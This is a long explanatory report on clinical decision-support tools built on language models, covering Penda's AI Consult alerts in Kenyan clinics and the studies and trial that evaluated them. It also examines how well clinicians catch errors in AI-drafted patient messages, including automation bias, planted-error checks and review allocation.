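Penda's developers first considered running the model when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back in front of the patient. They decided instead to run a check whenever the officer left an important field, such as the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs. The EHR sends the model the notes so far, without the patient's name, and the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

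- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

Only red is an interruptive alert. The software cannot order or cancel anything, so the officer makes every decision.

Testing revealed that acknowledging an alert could trigger a loop of further alerts. For example, a red alert about the previous field might appear while an officer is typing her clinical notes. When she acknowledges it, the software treats the click as a sign that she has finished and sends the half-written notes to the model. The model flags them as incomplete with another red alert, and acknowledging that one starts another check. The engineers fixed the loop by no longer counting an acknowledgement as a trigger.

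Other problems appeared only in working clinics. Replies slowed when many officers called the model at once, and engineers had to rebuild part of the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some officers wrote up their notes after sending the patient for medicines, so the advice came too late to use. Penda coached them to type during the visit, which was a large change for some.

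### Setting thresholds with words

Penda sets AI Consult's alert thresholds in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each set of notes. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarises the relevant guidelines, defines the red, yellow and green categories, and gives sample cases for each. AI Consult has no numeric threshold like the one in Epic's sepsis model. A hospital that uses Epic's model can raise the threshold from 6 to 14 and calculate from past data how many fewer alerts it will get.

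Penda wanted a red alert whenever vital signs such as temperature were missing, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. It added examples of this to the prompt. Early versions also sent red alerts when the patient's history was incomplete. These alerts were medically reasonable, but satisfying them would have required far longer notes than clinicians in a busy clinic could write, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. It also had to stop the model from flagging children's records that had no blood pressure, which Penda does not routinely measure in children.

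The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda added yellow for problems worth mentioning but not worth an interruption. It added the green tick because officers who saw nothing on the screen would wait in case an alert was still coming.

When thresholds are set this way, nobody can predict the effect of a new sentence without running the model on real notes again. Examples can also have side effects. A review of the button version found a case in which the model's advice followed the wording of its prompt instead of the patient's needs. Penda could at least measure the effects with its built-in "shadow mode" for silent testing.

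### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The tool ran in shadow mode for the others. Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared the two groups. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the paper's group counts (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without) add up to 39,579. OpenAI gives the larger group as 20,859, which matches the total, so the paper's figure probably has two digits swapped.

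A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main study period, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). They avoided one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

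The physicians often disagreed about whether a treatment contained an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement favours neither group, so it is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

The table uses the same ratings to check the colours. It gives the share of visits in which a physician found an error, grouped by the colour of the model's last response.

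| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Red was a useful warning about history, diagnosis and treatment. For tests, the colour had no relation to the physicians' judgments, although few visits ended in red and the estimate is uncertain. Red ratings for treatment were correct 68% of the time, compared with 13% to 26% for Epic's sepsis flags, but the base rate explains much of the difference, because about half of all visits contained a treatment error. The green ratings are more worrying, because one in three treatments with a green tick contained an error, and an officer who trusts the tick could miss it. That would be automation bias, which experiments with drafted messages have measured more directly.

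### What the officers learned

At the start, clinicians acted on few of the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response in at least one category was red. This share was 35% to 40% in both groups, though only one group could see the alerts. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual officers, and told each officer how their rate compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

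Errors followed a similar pattern. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the later improvement. Coaching probably helped, but Penda was also making the software faster and rewriting its prompts during that month, so the effect of coaching can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

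Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red in at least one category also fell, from 45% to 35%. Among the others, it stayed at 45% to 50%. The researchers conclude that officers learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. That is plausible, because the first response comes before any advice on that part of the visit. The officers may also have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag. Some of that is good practice, such as recording vital signs, but some may only have been a way to avoid pop-ups.

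Even at the lower rate, a pop-up appeared in more than a third of visits. An officer with the median of 395 study visits would have had a red alert in about 14 visits a week, while each nurse in the San Diego sepsis study received fewer than two alerts a month. Some officers complained that there were too many prompts, and the 10% of officers who left the most visits in red got worse towards the end of the study. Eleven weeks is too short to tell whether the others would tire of the alerts too.

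### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI Consult group and five about patients in the comparison group. Each group had one death. In the comparison group, a young adult died after a visit with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer couldn't see them because the tool was in shadow mode.

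In the AI Consult group, an infant died after a visit with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model had recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the visit was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and the software did not yet record acknowledgements. To investigate a death, the software has to record what it displayed and what the clinician did next, as well as what the model produced. These records also matter for liability when someone ignores a flag.

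In three other reports from the AI Consult group, the model missed the problem. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and in another case the officer overlooked a positive test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. But the reporting system relies on staff to notice and report problems, so it would not include bad advice that an officer followed without incident.

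### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports another test of the automatic version, a cluster-randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to AI Consult and 51 to the same EHR without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

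Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether each reported problem counted as a treatment failure. Treatment failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

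Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were about a quarter lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference is statistically significant.

The reversal most likely arose because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. Randomising officers does not balance the number of patients in each group at each clinic, and some officers see many more patients than others. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were sicker, or reported more problems by telephone, the AI Consult group would have more failures even if the tool helped.

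The next table uses the real patient numbers for these two clinics and made-up failure rates. Suppose that under usual care, treatment fails for 4% of patients at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline, and that AI Consult cuts both rates by a quarter.

| | Zimmerman | Pipeline | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with AI Consult | 1,088 | 90 | 1,178 |
| Expected failures with AI Consult | 32.6 (3%) | 0.7 (0.75%) | 33.3 (2.8%) |
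| Patients without AI Consult | 401 | 585 | 986 |
| Expected failures without AI Consult | 16.0 (4%) | 5.9 (1%) | 21.9 (2.2%) |

The tool helps at both clinics, yet the combined failure rate is higher with it, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic removes the paradox by comparing patients within the same clinic. Differences between officers could have had a similar effect, for example if one busy officer with many failures happened to be in the AI Consult group.

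The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but the whole estimated benefit depends on the statistical model, as it did in the Saudi sepsis trial. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it seems, because their method pulls small clinics' estimates towards the overall average. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures without mentioning that the raw count of failures was eight higher with the tool.

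The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. The trial began at the same company four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the trial had probably just spent weeks using the tool. If they learned from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

### Better notes and the same outcomes

In the trial, the six physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). Both results agree with the 2025 study. These process measures assess the care that clinicians give, while outcome measures such as treatment failure assess what happens to patients.

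Better notes may not help patients, partly because a note records care imperfectly. Suppose an officer always tells parents to bring a child back if the fever lasts three days, but rarely writes it down. AI Consult flags the missing advice, and he starts to type it. A physician reading his notes will see fewer errors, although the parents hear the same advice as before. In the 2025 study, officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters instead of 490 by the end. Errors fell most in history-taking (32%), which depends heavily on what the officer writes down.

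The trial's measures of specific decisions support this explanation. With the tool, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% without it. New diagnoses of high blood pressure and of malnutrition in children were also about as common in both groups. Antibiotics cost 15 US cents less per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. However, the researchers did this analysis after the trial and left out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

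Most mistakes in primary care also do no lasting harm, because most patients have illnesses that get better anyway. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. In the trial, only 2.0% of patients without it had a treatment failure. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, at most about 1 error in 28 would have led to a failure. At that rate, avoiding seven errors per 100 visits would prevent about 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000, with an uncertainty range from 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of five would require the tool to prevent the more dangerous errors.

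Patient-reported outcomes can also mislead. In the 2025 study, Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, and only about 39% answered. Among them, 3.8% of the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (P = 0.23). The researchers also found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when the officer had given them an inappropriate drug (7.9%) than when all their drugs were appropriate (12.3%). Patients who expect an antibiotic may be satisfied with one they don't need. If AI Consult persuaded officers not to prescribe unneeded antibiotics, it would look worse on a measure of how many patients seek care elsewhere.

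Another way to avoid depending on notes is to examine the patients again. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate language-model support at two Nigerian clinics. Re-examination costs far more per patient than rating notes, but it can detect an infection that the notes do not mention.

### A thousand red alerts

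The trial's physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's responses that came with red alerts. They judged 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so and 4.0% neutral. They judged the other 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate, 3.1% somewhat and 1.1% clearly.

Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If 35% of them produced a red alert, as at the end of the 2025 study, and 4.2% of those alerts gave bad advice, officers would receive red alerts with bad advice in about 5,900 visits a year. In about 1,500 of those visits, the advice would be clearly unsafe.

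Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the officer's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases. They had considered nearly 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, so most of the unjustified choices must have been failures to follow good advice. Even if all 284 justified choices were among the 805 cases where officers departed at least partly from the advice, the other 521 departures (65%) would be unjustified.

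This may be too harsh on the officers. The physicians worked from the records, which may not show that a patient refused a test, could not pay for it or had already had it elsewhere. They also read the model's advice before judging the officer, which could have made the advice seem like the obvious standard. Advice can also be appropriate without being useful. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong.

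Still, the result resembles that of the kidney trials, in which clinicians carried out only a third of good recommendations. A red alert forced officers to read the advice but not to act on it. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas in the 2025 study Penda ranked officers by how often they left an alert unresolved. A newer model might reduce the 4.2%, but officers would not necessarily follow the rest.

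### What an audit of 100 cases can rule out

Before Penda built the automatic version, its quality team audited 100 random cases from the button version. One had too little documentation to assess. The team scored the other 99 from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), and none scored below 3. Korom and colleagues write that this audit gave the company confidence to develop the tool further.

An audit that finds no harm does not mean that the rate of harm is zero. If a share p of all responses is harmful, the probability of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that could still plausibly produce a clean audit is the one for which this probability is 5%:

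(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This shortcut, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 cases, it means the true rate could have been as high as about 3%, which would be 12,000 harmful responses a year at 400,000 visits.

A larger review of the button version found many more. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, recruited Kenyan doctors to examine 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The doctors identified potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and those in 37 visits (2.5% of all visits) raised major concerns. They also found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% of visits. In one case the model misread "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

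If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by the audit team's standard, a random sample of 99 would have contained no harmful responses only about once in 3,000 attempts. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the clean audit. The company's staff and the outside doctors probably used different standards, or the cases differed. The results for major concerns are compatible, because an audit of 99 cases would find none about 8% of the time if the true rate were 2.5%. The rule of three accounts for chance but not for differences in how reviewers define harm.

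The doctors' standard was also uncertain. One doctor raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and when the researchers later checked the major cases, many were matters of judgement. In most of the major cases, the model had failed to flag a mistake already in the officer's notes rather than introduced a new one.

This also affects the review's most alarming finding, that officers adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Agweyu and colleagues do not know why. This may be partly because an officer can "adopt" advice that endorses an existing mistake by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually requires a change. The tool reduced a risk in 118 visits, and harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. This margin is much narrower than one would expect from a tool whose advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases.

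### How many patients a rare harm needs

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths. Independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. By the rule of three, zero related events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 1,560, or roughly 250 a year at Penda. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, as saying that AI can be integrated safely into clinical work. The trial's abstract also calls the tool safe, but its discussion section notes that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

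To detect a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many patients in each:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the outcome in the two groups. The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the total by 1.5.

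| Difference to detect | Patients per group | Total, allowing for shared officers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls by half, from 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure falls by 13%, from 2% to 1.74% | 43,000 | 128,000 |
| Death or hospital admission falls by a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27% | 60,000 | 180,000 |

The researchers set a target of 9,000 patients, enough to detect the difference in the top row after allowing for loss to follow-up. Halving treatment failures was an optimistic goal for software that only gives advice. The second row applies the 2025 study's 13% fall in treatment errors to treatment failures. The last row uses the rate of death or admission in the trial's comparison group.

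The trial's simulations showed that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and logistics. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers and chief AI officer at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

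At the trial's pace of 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years, and the model would be long out of date by then. Penda sees that many patients in about four months, so a trial built on routine records could be much faster. But Penda's routine telephone calls reached only about 39% of patients, so they could easily miss harm to those who didn't answer. By the same formula, a slight increase in the death rate would be as hard to detect as a slight decrease.

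### Who ran the studies

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Mostly Penda and OpenAI staff | Mostly Kenyan and British research institutes and PATH, with three Penda staff |
| Funding | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| OpenAI's role | Chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting | Gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, with no part in the design or analysis |
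| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

The trial team was more independent of the developers, but not entirely. Two of its members hold stock options in Penda, and Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. The trial still had stronger safeguards, including a published protocol, an independent safety board and physicians who judged treatment failures without seeing the model's advice.

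Both studies found better notes and neither found a significant benefit for patients, so their results agree more than their main findings suggest. The clearest difference is which result each team chose in advance as its main one. OpenAI's funding does not seem to have distorted the 2025 results, since a separate team with different raters found a similar improvement in the notes. A hospital reading about a similar tool should check whether the headline figure describes the notes or the patients.

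## Clinicians reviewing AI drafts about test results

AI Consult comments on what a clinician has written, whereas other tools draft a message explaining a patient's test results for a clinician to check. Nothing reaches the patient until the clinician sends it, so these tools show how well human reviewers catch a language model's errors.

Hospitals want these tools partly because US law requires them to release results to patients as soon as they are ready. A patient may read on her phone that her kidney function is "low" before her doctor has seen the result. Many doctors add a short comment in plain language, which takes time they often don't have.

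### What the drafting tools do

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, built its own tool within its EHR that drafts a comment interpreting test results when they arrive. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. The physician reviews each draft, edits it if necessary and sends it, but can also ignore it (Armitage, 2025, *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results*). The tool also draws on earlier results. It seems to use little else from the chart, since clinicians asked the developers to add more context from recent visit notes.

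Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, surveyed the primary care clinicians who tried the drafting tool between January and March 2025. Of 244 users, 93 replied, and 72% of them found it useful for laboratory results. They estimated a median saving of 1.1 minutes per result, though one reported losing 3.3 minutes. Accuracy drew the most complaints, and 13 of the 16 comments about it were negative. One clinician was not sure why the drafts left out some important laboratory values.

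Art, an assistant built into Epic's EHR, does the same job at Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston. It writes a draft while the clinician views the result in the inbox, and the clinician can edit it before sending. Memorial Hermann (2026) reported in September that Art had helped write over 55,000 messages, and that clinicians who started from a draft saved an average of nine seconds per comment. If clinicians saved that much on every message, the total would be about 138 hours across the system since the pilot in December 2025.

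Patients also sent 32% fewer follow-up messages when the clinician had started from Art's draft, and may have understood their results better. But clinicians choose when to use a draft, and they may use it mostly for simple results that raise few questions. A wrongly reassuring message would also reduce questions. One Stanford clinician, however, used the drafts less because patients wrote back with more questions.

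Epic's customers also use Art to draft replies to patients' messages. According to WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University in St Louis, Art reads the incoming message and relevant parts of the record, and a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards the draft. Most research on how well clinicians check drafts concerns these replies. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Memorial Hermann reported how many result comments contained errors, or how many of those errors clinicians caught.

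### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typing error in a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave information about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

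In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the four errors in AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each flawed draft unchanged. Only one doctor caught all four errors. Even so, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use, so Stanford's favourable survey is weak evidence that its drafts are safe.

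These figures also imply that at least 20% of doctors edited a bad draft but left the error in, perhaps changing the greeting or the tone, since at least 65% missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful checking would overestimate how well its doctors review drafts. Similarly, the US veterans' clinics could not tell from an opened notice whether anyone had acted on the result.

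The experiment had no comparison group of doctors who wrote replies from scratch, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. The patients were also invented. A doctor answering a real patient may remember that the child has been losing weight, which makes a stomach virus less plausible, but she may also be writing at 9 pm after a full clinic. The experiment used only four errors, and the two-thirds figure could have been quite different with others.

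*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots rarely used the drafts, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before being sent. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and superfluous details in the drafts can add to doctors' editing. However, records of edits include only the problems that doctors noticed.

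### Wrong statements and missing warnings

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing a problem that the system didn't flag). In the Biro experiment, the misspelt drug and the outdated vaccine advice could lead to errors of commission. The blood clot and the ketoacidosis could lead to errors of omission because the drafts didn't warn of them.

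Suppose a patient's blood panel has 20 values. Her cholesterol is slightly raised and her platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, are very low. If the draft states that her platelets are normal, the doctor can find the mistake by comparing one sentence with one number. If the draft discusses only the cholesterol, every sentence in it is true, and the doctor has to read all 20 values to find the omission. She would have done that without the software, so the draft saves her little time. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded conversations, also suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. They were among the main complaints at Stanford.

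Drafts also differ from alerts in that a clinician who makes no effort accepts them. Ignoring a kidney alert rejects its advice, but pressing "send" on a draft without checking it approves the text. The same lack of effort may therefore explain why clinicians in the kidney trials ignored most good recommendations while those in the Biro experiment let most bad drafts through.

### A trial of deliberately wrong advice

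Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint that NEJM AI later published. They recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

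Graders scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The second pair of figures averages over cases with good and bad advice. If the doctors in the flawed-advice group did as well as the others on their three sound cases, they were right in only about 62% of the three cases with errors, a drop of nearly 29 points despite the training. In most of those cases, doctors would still have reached the right answer against the advice or without consulting it.

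The trial compared doctors given flawed AI advice with doctors given correct AI advice, and no group worked without AI. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from correct advice helping one group rather than flawed advice harming the other. Better evidence of harm comes from a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

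### The arithmetic of reviewing drafts

The number of serious errors that reach patients depends on how many the model makes and what share the reviewers catch:

Errors reaching patients = drafts × error rate × (1 − share caught)

In a hypothetical example, a clinic sends 1,000 drafted result comments. Its model makes 50 serious errors and its doctors catch 60% of them, so 20 reach patients. The clinic then switches to a better model that makes 10. The doctors come to trust it, read faster and catch 20%, so 8 reach patients. The table adds two other possibilities.

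| | Serious errors in 1,000 drafts | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Better model, trusting reviewers | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| Better model, reviewers as careful as before | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Slightly better model, trusting reviewers | 30 | 20% | 6 | 24 |

Patients are safer with the better model, but the reviewers now add little. If each review takes a minute, reviewing 1,000 drafts takes about 17 hours. Reviewers caught one error for every 33 minutes of work with the old model, but catch only one every 8 hours or so with the better one. Even without review, 10 errors would get through with the better model, half as many as got through with the old model and careful review.

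The last row shows that if a model makes 30 errors instead of 50, but doctors relax as much as they did with the best model, more errors reach patients than before. A hospital that measures only the model's accuracy would miss this increase.

The fall from 60% to 20% is an assumption. Biro and colleagues cite earlier research in which complacency grew as automation became more reliable, and they suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors in their study less watchful. They did not test this by varying the number of errors. More than a fifth of their drafts were bad, which is probably far more than doctors would see in a well-run system. Doctors who see a serious error only once in 100 drafts might be even less watchful. A better model's remaining errors may also be harder to notice, because it no longer makes the obvious ones.

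Reviewers do much better at some tasks. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer of a dictated note can usually check the text against a recording or a memory of what the doctor said, but a reviewer of an AI interpretation has to work out the right answer first.

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, also found that review was useful. In their small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, some by editing AI drafts and the others from scratch. Specialists rated the edited drafts above the documents written from scratch in most areas of quality, and the unedited drafts lowest. The researchers chose a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite,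 for its quick responses, and a larger one might have left reviewers less to improve.

The time results suggest that drafts save less time on short documents. Doctors with drafts finished the long summaries about a minute sooner but took nearly a minute longer on the referrals, which take only about three minutes to write without a draft. Both differences could be due to chance. They are consistent with the nine seconds at Memorial Hermann, since a result comment is often only a few sentences long and checking it properly may take as long as writing it.

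### Showing the sources

One remedy is to show the evidence behind each claim so that the doctor can check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from an AI system, CORA, with the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own answers.

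The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When CORA was right, doctors who had been wrong switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did.

The same signal misled them when CORA was wrong. Doctors who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 decisions where no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 where a source did seem to support it.

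The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers had convincing sources. A doctor already persuaded by the wrong answer would probably also judge that the source supported it, so the study doesn't prove that citations caused doctors to give up correct answers. It does show that doctors often abandon a correct answer even after reading the sources and rating them one by one, which is more scrutiny than a result comment usually gets.

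Similarly, Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Doctors were less likely to believe wrong outputs, and less likely to doubt right ones, with a model whose use of tools they could verify than with a model that displayed only its reasoning.

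Comments on test results are easier to check than diagnoses in one way, because their main source is a number in the same record. If a draft wrongly said "your platelets are normal," a link to the platelet count would make the error easy to catch. Links would not help with a value the draft never mentions, but a simple rule could list beside the draft every out-of-range value it leaves out.

### Asking for the doctor's view first

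A doctor who forms an opinion before reading the draft can compare the two, but may still give up a correct answer. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the doctors answered before seeing CORA's answer, and they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) where they were right and CORA was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the study can't show whether answering first made this less common. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

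For result comments, this remedy also removes most of the reason for having the tool. A doctor who has to write "low platelets, repeat this week" before seeing the draft has already done the hard part, and saving nine seconds doesn't justify the extra step. The remedy would make more sense for results with a seriously abnormal value, where interpreting the result correctly matters far more than saving typing.

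### Warning lights and planted errors

In a newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to direct doctors' attention to doubtful advice. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score with a red, amber or green light. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families.

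Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the loss in the earlier trial, although the two are not directly comparable. The trial tested both cues together, so the separate effect of the lights is unknown. Half of the advice was wrong, so warnings were often justified. In a clinic where 1 draft in 100 has a serious error, most warnings could be false. A green light on a wrong draft could also make doctors more likely to accept it, as could the green ticks in Kenya.

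Another idea is for the software to occasionally insert a draft with a known mistake into the doctor's real queue, record whether she corrects it, and stop it from reaching the patient if she doesn't. The Biro experiment shows that planted errors can measure vigilance, but there seems to be no published trial of whether they improve it.

Planted errors would still be useful, because they are the most direct way to measure the share of errors that doctors catch, which the formula above uses. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. If each doctor saw one a week, a group of 30 would reach 100 in less than a month, while a single doctor would need about two years. Results for individual doctors would therefore be too uncertain to use for discipline, and doctors who feared discipline might start to game the test.

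### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

If doctors can't read every draft carefully, a hospital could ask them to review only some. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested a way to choose which ones. Their agent, a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers, questions a simulated patient, requests tests and submits a diagnosis. The same model is then given the evidence without the diagnosis or the reasoning, so that a persuasive but wrong argument can't raise the score, and rates on a five-level scale whether the evidence is enough to support a diagnosis.

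The hospital tests the method on some of its own past cases and sets a threshold that would accept the surest half of the diagnoses without review. It uses the threshold only if it can be confident that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are right. If it can't, the agent works through each case five times and the hospital tests whether the consensus is reliable enough. If that fails too, doctors review every diagnosis.

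The agent was right in 84% of 551 emergency cases covering seven common conditions. In the half where it was most confident, it was right 98.9% of the time (3 errors in 276 cases). The other 85 errors were in the half that went to doctors, so the agent would be wrong in almost a third of the cases they reviewed. Reviewers who find errors that often are unlikely to become complacent.

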